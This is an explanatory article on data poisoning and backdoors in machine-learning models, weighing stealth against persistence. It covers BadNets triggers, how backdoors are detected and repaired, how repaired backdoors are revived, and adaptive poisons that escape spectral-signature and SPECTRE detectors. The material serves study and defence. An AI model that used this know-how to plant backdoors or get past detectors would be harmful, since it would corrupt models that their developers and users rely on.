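# Undetectability versus robustness in data poisoning

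## What undetectable and robust mean in data poisoning

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters examples in a training set so that any machine-learning model trained on it misbehaves as the attacker wants. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known attack, on a system that generated signatures for computer worms, to 2006. Concern has grown since then because developers now train on data scraped from the web, most of which nobody has read. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training sets, cites a finding that someone could have controlled 0.01% of an image collection such as LAION-400M (about 40,000 of 400 million images) by buying expired domain names that the collection still linked to.

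An attacker who poisons training data wants the poison to work, to go unnoticed, and to keep working after the defender tries to clean up the model. Researchers usually call the second aim "undetectability" and the third "robustness". They use both words for several different things, which causes some of the disagreement over whether the two aims conflict.

### A backdoor, step by step

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the standard example, using small greyscale images of handwritten digits. A network trained on clean data read 99.5% of these correctly. To poison the training set, the researchers copied some images at random, brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy (a spot that is always dark in the originals), and gave the copies a wrong label, so that a 1 with the bright pixel was labelled, say, a 5. Then they trained the usual network on the enlarged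 set. The rule "bright corner pixel means 5" fits the altered images perfectly and adds almost no error on the rest, so the network learned it while also learning to read ordinary digits.

Gu and colleagues tried all 90 combinations of true digit and false label. On ordinary images the error rate rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases it fell slightly. On marked images the network gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time. The hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the pattern that sets it off is the trigger. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs, and the attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. A good backdoor has an attack success rate close to 100% and leaves clean accuracy unchanged. Routine testing on data held back from training does not reveal the backdoor because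 none of those images carries the trigger.

The same attack also worked on street signs. After training on doctored pictures, a detector misclassified more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

There are two reasons not to read too much into this early experiment. One is that it used a lot of poison. The digit attack still worked when doctored images made up 10% of the training set, but no outsider controls that much of the web. The number of poisoned examples is called the poison count, and their share of the training set is the poison rate. Later experiments needed far less poison. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) got a near-perfect backdoor from 50 doctored images in a training set of 50,000, a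 poison rate of 0.1%.

The other reason is that the attacker in *BadNets* trains the model himself, as a contractor might, and can adjust the training settings if the model doesn't learn the backdoor. A data poisoner has less power. In Lukas and Kerschbaum's threat model, which is the relevant one for data poisoning proper, the attacker slips a limited number of examples into a dataset that someone else collects, and later adds the trigger to inputs of his choice. He can influence what the model learns but not how its weights encode it. The defender controls everything from data collection to deployment and also has a small set of trusted examples, too few to train a good model from scratch.

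### Other kinds of poison

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers, describes two uses of poisoned data besides backdoors. Indiscriminate poisoning aims to make the model worse on ordinary inputs in general. In an early case that NIST describes, researchers wrote training spam full of words that appear in legitimate mail, and the filter began to discard legitimate mail. In targeted poisoning, the attacker picks particular inputs in advance and wants the model to get only those wrong. This needs no trigger at test time, but an attack built for one image is not expected to work on another.

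How easily poisoning is detected depends heavily on the attacker's goal. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers overall accuracy, which every developer monitors, so NIST calls such attacks "usually detectable". But the developer notices only after paying for the training. Backdoors and targeted poisons leave overall accuracy unchanged, so a result about "poisoning" that considers only indiscriminate attacks may have little bearing on backdoors.

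In the digit example, a person reading the data would see a 1 labeled 5 and might become suspicious. A clean-label poison avoids this because the attacker changes the example's content slightly and the label stays correct. Attackers often use this method less for stealth than because they can't control the labels. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file but antivirus tools label it.

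Clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned examples than attacks that use wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Lukas and Kerschbaum achieved an attack success rate of 69% with five wrong-label images, while a clean-label version of the same attack took 750 images to reach 60%. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) concludes that checking labels is not enough and that defenders also have to examine how the model represents the examples internally.

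### Where a defender can look

An obvious first step is to check each training example on its own, to see whether it lies far from its neighbours and whether its label matches its content. One older method that NIST describes adds examples one at a time and discards any that lower the model's accuracy. These checks can miss poisoned examples that look normal individually. For instance, a bright pixel in the corner of one photograph is unremarkable, and the pattern only shows when fifty photographs with the same label have it.

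A defender can therefore test the dataset as a whole. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. It tests whether a data source that was once clean has since been poisoned, a question that can have an answer even if nobody can identify the bad examples.

A defender can also inspect the trained model. Someone who downloads a model may never see its training data and has only the weights to examine. A common technique is trigger reconstruction, which searches for a small pattern that makes the model give the same answer whatever image it is added to. Once the model is in use, a defender can screen incoming inputs for anything that resembles a trigger.

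A poison hidden in one of these places may still be detectable in another. Checking the labels won't reveal a clean-label poison, but when Lukas and Kerschbaum compared backdoors of similar strength, the clean-label one was, if anything, slightly easier to detect in the trained model.

How much of the model the defender sees also matters. White-box access means seeing the weights, and black-box access means seeing only the model's answers to queries. Papers differ in whose access these terms describe. Cinà and colleagues use them for what the attacker knows, while *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses them for what the detector may inspect.

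### Three strengths of "undetectable"

Most experimental papers call an attack undetectable if it got past one or a few particular detectors. The result applies only to the detectors tested, and a better detector can later overturn it. Goldwasser and colleagues complain that empirical work mostly uses "undetectable" colloquially, which leads to a cat-and-mouse game between attacks and defences.

They propose a much stronger standard, borrowed from cryptography. Suppose there are two piles of models, one from honest training and one from tampered training. A tester receives a model from one of the piles and answers "tampered" or "clean". The tester's advantage is the difference between how often it answers "tampered" for the tampered pile and how often it does so for the honest pile. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every tester that runs in feasible time has a negligible advantage.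 *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) writes the condition as

$$\left|\Pr_{Z\sim P}[A(Z)=1]-\Pr_{Z\sim Q}[A(Z)=1]\right|\le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$$

P and Q are the two piles, λ is a security parameter (roughly the length of the secret key), and A is any tester whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in λ. "Negligible" means shrinking faster than one over any polynomial in λ, so 1/2^λ is negligible but 1/λ^10 is not. The guarantee covers detectors that nobody has invented yet, but it rests on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in feasible time.

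In the strongest sense, which Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) call statistically undetectable in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, the two piles are so similar that no test can separate them, however long it runs. They measure the gap by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two piles' probabilities for any event. No tester's advantage can exceed this distance. If it is 0.02, someone who gets a model from a pile chosen by a fair coin can guess the pile correctly at most 51% of the time.

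The attackers in both of these cryptographic papers control the training itself, so neither result shows that a data poisoner could do the same.

### Measuring detectability

Only the weakest sense of undetectable can be measured in an experiment, and it is usually measured by the AUC ("area under the curve"). A detector gives every model a suspicion score, and the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half.

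Suppose a detector scores three poisoned models at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three clean ones at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The poisoned models at 0.9 and 0.6 outscore all three clean ones, and the one at 0.3 outscores only one. The detector therefore ranks seven of the nine poisoned-clean pairs correctly, which gives an AUC of 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Lukas and Kerschbaum report that their 50-image backdoor on CIFAR-10 had an attack success rate of 100% and left clean accuracy at 95.2%, against 95.3% without poison. Their own detector had an AUC of 0.76, which means that, given one poisoned and one clean model, it would pick out the poisoned one about three times in four. That is well above chance, but few people would want to discard an expensive model on that evidence.

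An AUC doesn't specify the score at which to flag a model as poisoned. In the small example above, catching all three poisoned models means flagging every model that scores 0.3 or more, including two of the three clean ones. The AUC also doesn't account for how rare poisoned models are. If one model in a thousand is poisoned, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of clean models raises about fifty false alarms for every true one.

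### Two opposite uses of "robust"

Lukas and Kerschbaum call an attack robust if it keeps working after the defender has tried to repair the model. Cinà and colleagues use "robust training" to mean a defense that limits what bad examples can do. More robustness therefore helps the attacker in the first sense and the defender in the second.

*Persistence* is a clearer word for an attack's robustness, and Goldwasser and colleagues already use it for backdoors that survive further training. A defender can remove any backdoor by wiping the weights, but this destroys the model, so a persistence figure is meaningful only alongside the accuracy that the defender is willing to lose. Lukas and Kerschbaum allow a loss of two percentage points and count a model as repaired once the attack success rate is 5% or less. Within that accuracy limit, their own repair method, using trusted data equal to 1%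 of the training set, reduced the 50-image backdoor's success rate from 100% to 3%. An older method, Neural Attention Distillation, left it at 98% with the same data. Persistence, like detectability, therefore depends on which defence is used.

A backdoor can also survive retraining that isn't intended to remove it. Gu and colleagues took their poisoned network for American street signs and retrained its last layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. A network retrained from an unpoisoned original classified 72.7% and 70.2% correctly.

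On the defender's side, a *robust learner* is a training method whose output changes little when a limited number of examples are poisoned. One design in NIST's list splits the training set into separate parts, trains a model on each, and has the models vote. If each poisoned example can land in only one part, it can change only one vote. With 100 models and a vote of 70 to 30, nineteen poisoned examples can at worst narrow the result to 51 to 49, which leaves the prediction unchanged. A certificate is a proof that no poisoning within a stated limit can change a given prediction, but it doesn't show whether the data was poisoned.

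### Three views and four questions

Some researchers think strong poisons are easy to detect. Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018) found in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* that the most damaging points lay so far from ordinary data that a simple outlier check caught them. Lukas and Kerschbaum later described a similar trade-off between undetectability and persistence for backdoors. Others argue that a strong poison can stay hidden because defenders can't distinguish a trigger from the data's natural features without assuming something about the attack. A third view is that developers should focus on training models that tolerate some poison, whether or not anyone finds it, instead of searching for it.

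These camps disagree on four questions. Can a defender who knows nothing about the attack be guaranteed to detect it? How much harm can a poison do if it first has to pass a filter? Can someone who controls only the data plant a cryptographically undetectable backdoor? And does a trade-off measured mostly on image classifiers hold for large language models?

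## The view that strong poisons are easy to detect

A poisoned example does damage only by changing what the model learns. Some researchers argue that whatever makes an example influential also makes it, or the model trained on it, look unusual. If they are right, an attacker who wants a bigger effect runs a bigger risk of discovery, and the attacks that would do the most damage if undetected may be the easiest to stop.

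### The most damaging points are outliers

Frederickson and colleagues came to this view in 2018 while studying an attack on LASSO, a way of training a linear classifier that selects the few features that matter by setting most feature weights to zero. The attack searches for the one extra training point that would raise the classifier's error the most. When they reproduced it on a small artificial dataset, the point moved outwards until it reached the boundary set by the attacker, and nothing in the data justified that boundary. Some data has natural limits, since a pixel can't be brighter than white, but the word counts used by a spam filter have none, because an email can repeat a word any number of times.

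The attacker therefore has to choose between a point among the ordinary data, which blends in but barely affects the classifier, and a point far outside it, which would do a lot of harm if it stayed in but which a simple check can find and remove.

Frederickson and colleagues tested four standard outlier detectors on three public datasets: spam emails, credit applications, and the 1984 voting records of 435 members of the US House of Representatives. For each dataset, they mixed two attack points with 40 genuine examples and had each detector rank them. Three of the detectors ranked the attack points as the most suspicious on every dataset. One of these three was a simple check that measured only the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour.

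That test was a little unfair to the attacker, because the attack made no attempt to hide. The researchers therefore added a penalty to the quantity that the attacker maximises:

$$\max_{x_c}\; W(x_c)-\phi\,\Lambda(x_c)$$

Here x_c is the attack point, W is the damage it does (the classifier's loss), Λ is how much it looks like an outlier, and φ is how much weight the attacker gives Λ. When φ is zero, this is the original attack. The experiments used a very crude Λ, which was zero if the point was within a set distance of the nearest genuine example and infinite otherwise. With a tight limit, the attack points were rarely ranked the most suspicious, and most scored well below the top.

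This kind of poison can evade detection, but it then does much less damage. On an artificial dataset of 50 ordinary points, a single unrestricted attack point lowered the classifier's accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%, averaged over 50 runs. When the defender discarded points that lay too far from their neighbours, accuracy fell only to about 94%, roughly a quarter of the unrestricted drop, even though the attacker's penalty used the same distance rule as the filter. A strict filter also discards genuine data when new examples stop resembling old ones.

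Frederickson and colleagues also suggested that more robust learners make the dilemma worse for the attacker. A poisoned point must be more extreme to do the same harm to such a learner, which should make it easier to detect. They drew this as a conceptual diagram and did not measure it. Their support came from a different kind of attack, which alters the inputs to a trained model. Digits altered to fool a simple linear classifier looked wrong, while alterations that fool deep networks are very hard to detect.

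All of this concerns indiscriminate poisoning of a linear model, where the attacker has to shift the whole classifier. A backdoor doesn't need extreme examples, as *BadNets* showed with a single bright pixel, so a distance check is unlikely to find it. The claim that strong backdoors are also easy to detect needs other evidence, most of which comes from Lukas and Kerschbaum.

### Too much poison and too little

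According to Lukas and Kerschbaum, an attacker who plants many poisoned examples, which they call over-poisoning, makes the backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. Under-poisoning makes it harder to detect but weaker and easier to remove. They criticise earlier work for testing detection and repair separately, and so crediting attackers for beating one defence at a time. A real defender can use both, discarding or retraining a model that looks suspicious and repairing one that doesn't.

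They define a game for each half of the problem. In the robustness game, the attacker adds m poisoned images to n clean ones, and the defender trains a model on the mixture. The defender then uses a small set of trusted, correctly labelled images to alter the model in any way that lowers its accuracy by at most two points. The attacker then puts his trigger on new images. Persistence is the share of these images that the model still gives the attacker's label.

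The detectability game uses two training sets of equal size, one with n clean and m poisoned images and the other with n + m clean images. A model is trained on each, and the defender receives one of the two models, chosen by a coin flip. He can inspect its weights and use his trusted images, but he never sees the training data. He then guesses whether the model is poisoned. The game therefore doesn't measure how obvious the poison would be to someone who opened the dataset.

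### Repair with a few trusted images

The repair method relies on an image classifier's latent representation of each image, a list of numbers that the classifier computes before it chooses a label. Similar images get similar lists. Other researchers had noticed that images with a trigger form a tight cluster of their own. Lukas and Kerschbaum wanted to move the clean images away from that cluster so that the model would no longer confuse triggered images with the attacker's chosen class.

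They copy the poisoned model, freeze the original, and train the copy on the trusted images to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{CE}+\lambda_S\,\mathrm{SLOL}+\lambda_P\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert_2$$

CE is the ordinary classification loss on the trusted images, which keeps the copy accurate. The last term is the distance between the frozen weights and the copy's weights. It keeps the copy close to the original so that it doesn't lose what it couldn't relearn from so few trusted images. The two λ's set how much each term counts.

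SLOL, the "soft latent orthogonalization loss", is the part aimed at the backdoor. For each class i, take the average latent representation of the trusted images, and call it C_i in the original and Ĉ_i in the copy. Each pair of classes contributes

$$\cos(C_i-C_j,\;\hat C_i-\hat C_j)+\cos(\hat C_i,\hat C_j)$$

A cosine of 1 means two directions coincide, and 0 means they are at right angles. The first cosine is high when the copy still arranges the two classes as the original did, and the second is high when the copy places them in the same direction. Training lowers both, so the copy has to rearrange its classes, while the trusted images keep it accurate on clean pictures. Training uses no triggered images, so Lukas and Kerschbaum expect those images to stay where they were, now far from the class the attacker wanted.

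They argue that this should work against data poisoning in particular. Because a poisoner can't choose which weights store the backdoor, there is probably a set of weights close to the poisoned ones that has the same abilities but not the backdoor.

### Detection by comparing two models

Their detector improves on Neural Cleanse, an earlier method that reconstructs a possible trigger for each class. If one class's trigger is much smaller than the others, the model probably has a backdoor.

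But clean networks also have patterns like this. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse found one that pushed images into the airplane class even though no attacker had planted it. The pattern looked like an airplane, so the network's answer was fairly reasonable. A search that keeps finding natural weaknesses can miss the planted one.

Lukas and Kerschbaum therefore repair the model first and then search for a pattern that fools the original while the repaired copy still classifies correctly. A planted trigger should fool only the original, whereas an airplane-shaped pattern should fool both models, so the search is unlikely to settle on it. Each class gets a suspicion score that compares the pattern's effect on the two models, and the highest of these is the score for the whole model. This detector beat Neural Cleanse at every poison count they tried.

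A reconstructed pattern can reveal a backdoor without looking much like the real trigger, which makes it poorly suited to repairing the model. The researchers used Neural Cleanse to retrain CIFAR-10 models to ignore the patterns it had found, using trusted data equal to 1% of the training set. The attacks still succeeded between 13% and 95% of the time.

### What Lukas and Kerschbaum measured

They varied the number of poisoned images for a BadNets-style backdoor, whose trigger was a small picture of an apple covering less than 1% of the image. On CIFAR-10, five poisoned images gave an attack success rate of 69% and a detection AUC of 0.56, which is little better than guessing. Twenty raised the success rate to 99% but also raised the AUC to 0.80, so the stronger backdoor was noticeably easier for this detector to find.

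The attack was much harder on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. With 100 poisoned images, the AUC was 0.57, about the same as for five images on CIFAR-10, but the backdoor worked only 3% of the time. With 4,000, it worked 93% of the time and the AUC was 0.96 (the paper's summary table gives 97% and 0.97). These figures are the best evidence for the view, because on ImageNet this backdoor either rarely worked or was almost certain to be found.

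These results come from very few models, though. The researchers trained 20 models for each poison count on CIFAR-10 but only three on ImageNet, where training takes a lot of compute. They trained the CIFAR-10 models from scratch, but for ImageNet they took a clean, publicly available model and trained it a little further on poisoned data. Either the larger dataset or the different training could explain why the backdoor was easier to detect on ImageNet, and Lukas and Kerschbaum say the test still needs repeating on large models poisoned from the start.

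They then tested six attacks in both games, using the same poisoned models in each game. The last column below gives each attack's success rate after repair with trusted data equal to 1% of the training set.

| Dataset and trigger | Poisoned images | Success before repair | AUC | Success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 50 | 100% | 0.76 | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, partly covered patch | 50 | 100% | 0.73 | 0% |
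| CIFAR-10, faint overlay | 50 | 94% | 0.65 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial noise | 500 | 98% | 0.68 | 1% |
| CIFAR-10, reflection | 500 | 38% | 0.70 | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, warping | 500 | 29% | 0.65 | 4% |
| ImageNet, patch | 4,000 | 97% | 0.97 | 20% |
| ImageNet, partly covered patch | 4,000 | 75% | 1.00 | 48% |
| ImageNet, faint overlay | 4,000 | 56% | 0.95 | 44% |
| ImageNet, adversarial noise | 500, each repeated 50 times | 46% | 0.55 | 7% |
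| ImageNet, reflection | 500, each repeated 50 times | 74% | 1.00 | 3% |
| ImageNet, warping | 500, each repeated 50 times | 20% | 0.63 | 2% |

On CIFAR-10, the repair needed 500 trusted images to bring every attack's success rate below 5%, the threshold at which Lukas and Kerschbaum count a model as repaired. On ImageNet, trusted images amounting to 1% of the dataset were too few for four of the six attacks. Using 2.5% brought all six to 5% or less, again within the two-point limit on lost accuracy. But 2.5% of ImageNet is about 31,000 images, and someone has to make sure that each one is clean.

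The researchers ran each repair only once, so small differences between methods mean very little. On ImageNet, ordinary further training with weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) did almost as well as their own method with 1% trusted data. The larger gaps are less likely to be due to chance. On the CIFAR-10 patch backdoor, for instance, Fine-Pruning, an older method that resets little-used parts of the network before retraining it, left the attack with a success rate of 69%.

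Lukas and Kerschbaum also attacked their own defences with two backdoors designed to survive them. The first used only poisoned data and spread the trigger over several patterns. Repair weakened the link between each pattern and the attacker's class but did not fully break it, so the patterns together still succeeded at least 35% of the time. Repair failed even with trusted data equal to 5% of the training set. But this attack was highly detectable, as the trade-off predicts. The second kept a success rate of at least 75% with an AUC of 0.66 or less, but its attacker controlled the training process and could choose which weights held the backdoor.

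Repair with 1% trusted data mostly failed on CLIP, a much larger OpenAI model that links images with text. Removing some backdoors completely would have lowered accuracy by up to eight points. But the detector still identified the poisoned CLIP models reliably. Across all tests, the researchers found no attack using poisoned data alone that was both persistent and hard to detect.

### Where the trade-off weakens

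The results support that last claim better than the broader one that strong poisons are easy to detect. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial-noise trigger worked 98% of the time with a detection AUC of 0.68, while the reflection trigger worked only 38% of the time and was slightly easier to detect. On ImageNet, the adversarial-noise trigger worked 46% of the time with an AUC of 0.55, so the detector did barely better than chance. Strength and detectability rise together when the attacker adds more of the same poison, but changing the trigger can make a poison stronger without making it easier to detect. Lukas and Kerschbaum concede that they learned little about how a trigger's size, position or complexity affects the result.

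The results for clean-label poison are similar. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor made with 750 clean-label images had a detection AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.56 for a slightly stronger one made with five wrong-label images. This gap is larger than Lukas and Kerschbaum's description suggests, and the more detectable backdoor used far more poisoned images but was not the stronger attack.

The relationship between persistence and detectability fits the theory better, since no attack in the table was both persistent and hard to detect. The three ImageNet backdoors that kept success rates of 20% or more after repair all had AUCs of at least 0.95, and the two with AUCs below 0.65 were almost entirely removed. The reflection trigger on ImageNet was both easy to detect and easy to remove, so an attacker doesn't necessarily gain persistence by giving up stealth.

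The trade-off does weaken when the attacker keeps adding poison to a backdoor that already works. On CIFAR-10, detectability stopped rising once the success rate was close to 100%, with an AUC of 0.80 for 20 poisoned images and 0.76 for 50. This is probably because the detector looks for a pattern that controls the model, and once the trigger works on nearly every image, more poison makes that pattern little easier to find. But persistence kept rising. Removing a backdoor made with ten images lowered clean accuracy by about one point, while removing one made with 2,000 lowered it by nearly two. After the first few dozen images, an attacker could apparently make removal more damaging to accuracy without making the backdoor easier to detect.

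That gain is modest, since the defender could still remove the backdoor within his limit. The attacker may also make the poison easier to find in the training data. In a dataset of 50,000 images, 2,000 with the same apple in the corner are far easier to notice than 20. The detectability game doesn't account for this because the defender sees only the model.

Relying on repair to deal with whatever the detector misses also has a practical drawback. A defender who can't tell which models are poisoned has to repair all of them, which loses some accuracy on the clean ones. The repair is quick, taking from a few minutes to an hour on one graphics processor for the smaller networks. Whether losing a point or two of accuracy is acceptable depends on the model and on how likely poisoning is.

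### Whether repair lasts

Lukas and Kerschbaum argue that hidden backdoors are not much of a threat, but they assume that a repaired model stays repaired. Their test ends as soon as the backdoor's success rate has dropped. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin et al., 2024) examines what happens afterwards.

They planted four kinds of backdoor in image classifiers and repaired the models with five recent methods. On CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training set poisoned, every method reduced every attack's success rate to below 6%. They then trained each repaired model briefly on 1,000 images, one to ten of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. The patch backdoor's success rate returned to 100% after all five methods, and the other three returned to between 55% and 100%.

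The repaired models must have kept something of the original backdoor that the short training brought back, because the few triggered images were not enough to teach a new one. Min and colleagues tested this by giving the same brief training to a network that had never been poisoned, and the backdoor's success rate in that network stayed at or below about 8%. They used so few triggered images because ten images with the patch would have started to teach the backdoor to a clean network.

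The repair that did last was retraining the poisoned model on images with the real trigger and the correct label. The backdoor's success rate then stayed below 5%, even after the same brief training. A real defender doesn't know the trigger, so this mostly shows that complete removal is possible in principle.

To explain the difference, Min and colleagues blended the weights of the backdoored model with those of each repaired one:

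$$W_t=(1-t)\,W_0+t\,W_1$$

W_0 is the backdoored model and W_1 the repaired one, so lowering t from 1 moves the blend from the repaired model back towards the backdoored one. For the model repaired with the real trigger, the backdoor stayed inactive until the blend was more than 80% backdoored model. For the models given ordinary repairs, over 20% of the attack success had come back by about the halfway point, which shows that those repairs had moved the model only just far enough to switch the backdoor off.

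This raises doubts about Lukas and Kerschbaum's method, which deliberately keeps the repaired weights close to the poisoned ones. The method also forces the network to rearrange its internal representations, which might be enough to prevent a relapse. It was not among the five methods Min and colleagues tested, so their experiments can't tell us whether it is.

In the retraining test, the backdoor returns only if someone trains the repaired model on data the attacker can poison. But many developers adapt finished models to new tasks, and only a handful of the 1,000 images in this test had to be poisoned. Min and colleagues also revived backdoors without changing the repaired weights, by making small computed changes to the triggered images. This raised the success rate by an average of 66 percentage points. When they used changes computed for one repair method on models repaired with another,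 the average success rate was 32%. They computed the changes using a retrained copy of the repaired model, which an outside attacker might not have.

They proposed a longer-lasting repair, Path-Aware Minimization. It reconstructs the trigger as closely as it can, then trains the model to answer correctly even if its weights move part of the way back towards the backdoored version. After the same brief retraining, average attack success rates were between 4% and 5% on CIFAR-10 and about 1% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, a cut-down ImageNet with 200 classes, the average was 7.5%, although the paper's text gives a figure below 4.5% for all three datasets.

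The more lasting repair also reduced clean accuracy more, by about two points on CIFAR-10, three on CIFAR-100 and nearly five on Tiny-ImageNet. Under the two-point limit that Lukas and Kerschbaum set, the repairs on the two harder datasets would not count as successes.

The two papers also disagree about small amounts of poison. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that fewer poisoned images made a backdoor easier to remove. Min and colleagues didn't test poison rates below 1% because, they say, most repair methods struggle when the rate is extremely low. Even at 1%, they left out the clean-label attack because most of the defences couldn't remove it properly in the first place. Backdoors made with little poison may therefore be easy to remove with Lukas and Kerschbaum's method but not with others. If so, an attacker who uses little poison gets both stealth and persistence against those other methods,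 which the trade-off is supposed to rule out. Min and colleagues measured only persistence, so their results don't show whether the backdoors that came back were also hard to detect.

### When the defender finds the poison

If detection works perfectly, the defender knows which training examples are bad and can retrain from scratch without them. This removes their influence completely, but for a large model it often takes too much compute. Machine unlearning is meant to require less compute by adjusting the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples.

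Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, gave eight unlearning methods the full list of poisoned examples. The attacks included backdoor, targeted and indiscriminate poisoning of image classifiers and language models. No method undid all of them, even with a fairly generous computing budget, and a method that helped with one attack or task could fail on another. They concluded that unlearning currently offers limited benefit over retraining, though some methods showed promise.

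They also designed a harmless poison to measure what unlearning leaves behind. They added random noise ξ to some training images and recorded it. For each of these images they then computed

$$I=\frac{\langle g,\xi\rangle}{\varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_2}$$

where g describes how the model's loss changes with small changes to the clean version of the image, and ε is the size of the noise. If the model never saw the noise, g and ξ have nothing to do with each other and the values average about zero. A model trained on the noisy images gives a positive average. Perfect unlearning would bring the average back to zero, so anything above that is a trace of the poison. The check needs only one training run, whereas many earlier tests of unlearning needed hundreds.

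*The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that even when all the data is clean, slightly altered test inputs can reveal differences between a model that has unlearned some examples and one retrained without them. The paper is about privacy, but its result is another reason to doubt that an adjusted model is as good as one that never saw the data.

In practice the defender rarely has the full list of poisoned examples. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that if he finds only some of them, even retraining from scratch fails, because the examples he missed teach the new model the same trigger. Their unlearning method for this situation reduced the average loss of accuracy to 1.41%, from 5.68% with the method it builds on. A defender who knows only that a model is poisoned can still discard it, but he will need cleaner data to train the next one.

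## The view that a strong poison can stay hidden

Every detector measures a specific property, such as how far an example lies from its neighbours or how small a pattern can control the model. The attacker cares about how the model responds to the trigger. Some researchers argue that a stronger response needn't make the detector's measurement more abnormal. If a backdoor can work while that measurement stays in its normal range, the detector will miss a strong poison as easily as a weak one.

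On this view, the trade-off that Lukas and Kerschbaum measured is specific to their detector and the attacks they tried, and a different poison could avoid it. Their detector could hardly pick up the adversarial-noise trigger on ImageNet, which gives this view some support.

### Spectral signatures

For a while, it seemed that no backdoor could avoid the detection method in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018). The paper notes that after a wrong-label attack, the images labelled "bird" consist of a large group of real birds and a small group of, say, airplanes with a trigger. The two groups overlap too much in raw pixels to tell apart. But training amplifies the trigger because it is the best clue to the label of the doctored airplanes, and so the two groups move apart in the network's internal features.

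The defender trains a network on the suspect data and then takes one label at a time. He lists the features R(x_i) of every example with that label, subtracts their average R̄, and finds the direction v along which the results vary most. Each example gets an outlier score:

$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender deletes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest. Since he doesn't know which label the attacker chose, he deletes examples from every label, each time removing 1.5 times the maximum number of poisoned examples he expects.

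The direction v tends to point at the poison because a gap between two groups adds variance. If a share ε of the examples are poisoned and the group averages differ by Δ, the gap adds ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance in the direction of Δ. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the groups almost completely whenever

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where σ² is the most that either group varies in any direction. With 5% poison, the averages have to be about 11σ apart, and with 1% about 24σ. The method can work with smaller gaps, since the researchers didn't try to find the best constant, but the formula shows why a little poison is harder to find than a lot.

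On CIFAR-10, they added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. The attacks in their main table succeeded between 74% and almost 100% of the time. After one round of deletion, more than half of the poisoned datasets had no poison left, and the worst still had 57 poisoned images. The retrained networks gave the attacker's label at most one percentage point more often than a network trained on clean data. Researchers still adapt the method to new settings. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts it to models that read program code.

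*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reported an early failure of the method, on poison with correct labels and no visible trigger. The defender knew which class contained the poison. Of that class's 800 images, 100 were poisoned, and the defender flagged 135. For most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images were poisoned, apparently because the network's features barely separated the poison from the clean images.

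### Poison that blends into its class

In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) asked whether a data poisoner could deliberately prevent the separation. Earlier attacks had done so by controlling the training, but here the victim trained her own model from scratch. The researchers designed two "adaptive" attacks that discourage the network from learning the trigger as a separate rule, so that its features for a poisoned image also reflect the image's actual content.

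They compared these with six ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10, each using 150 mislabelled images. SPECTRE, which is newer and stronger than spectral signatures, also looks for a separate group in the features.

| Attack | Success with no defence | Poison that spectral signatures removed | Poison that SPECTRE removed | Success after SPECTRE and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary attacks | 89–99.9% | 54–98% | 96–100% | 1–8% |
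| Adaptive, faint overlay | 76.5% | 13% | 7% | 69% |
| Adaptive, patches | 97.5% | 10% | 0% | 95% |

The ordinary version of the overlay attack succeeded 89% of the time, but success fell to 56.5% when Qi and colleagues strengthened the concealment further. Concealment barely weakened the patch attack. In a separate comparison, the patches succeeded 100% of the time without concealment, and SPECTRE removed 95% of the poison. With concealment, the same patches succeeded 98.8% of the time, and SPECTRE removed none of the poison. This is probably the best experimental evidence against a general trade-off, because the attack lost only about one percentage point of success and escaped a detector that had caught nearly all of the poison.

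But the concealment weakened badly when the attacker used around 1,000 mislabelled images, because the network then learned a strong signal for the trigger anyway. On another type of network, VGG-16, the older spectral signatures defence still removed more than half of the poison from both adaptive attacks, while SPECTRE removed none. Someone who already knew which images were poisoned could still see a difference between them and the clean images, so a better detector might find it.

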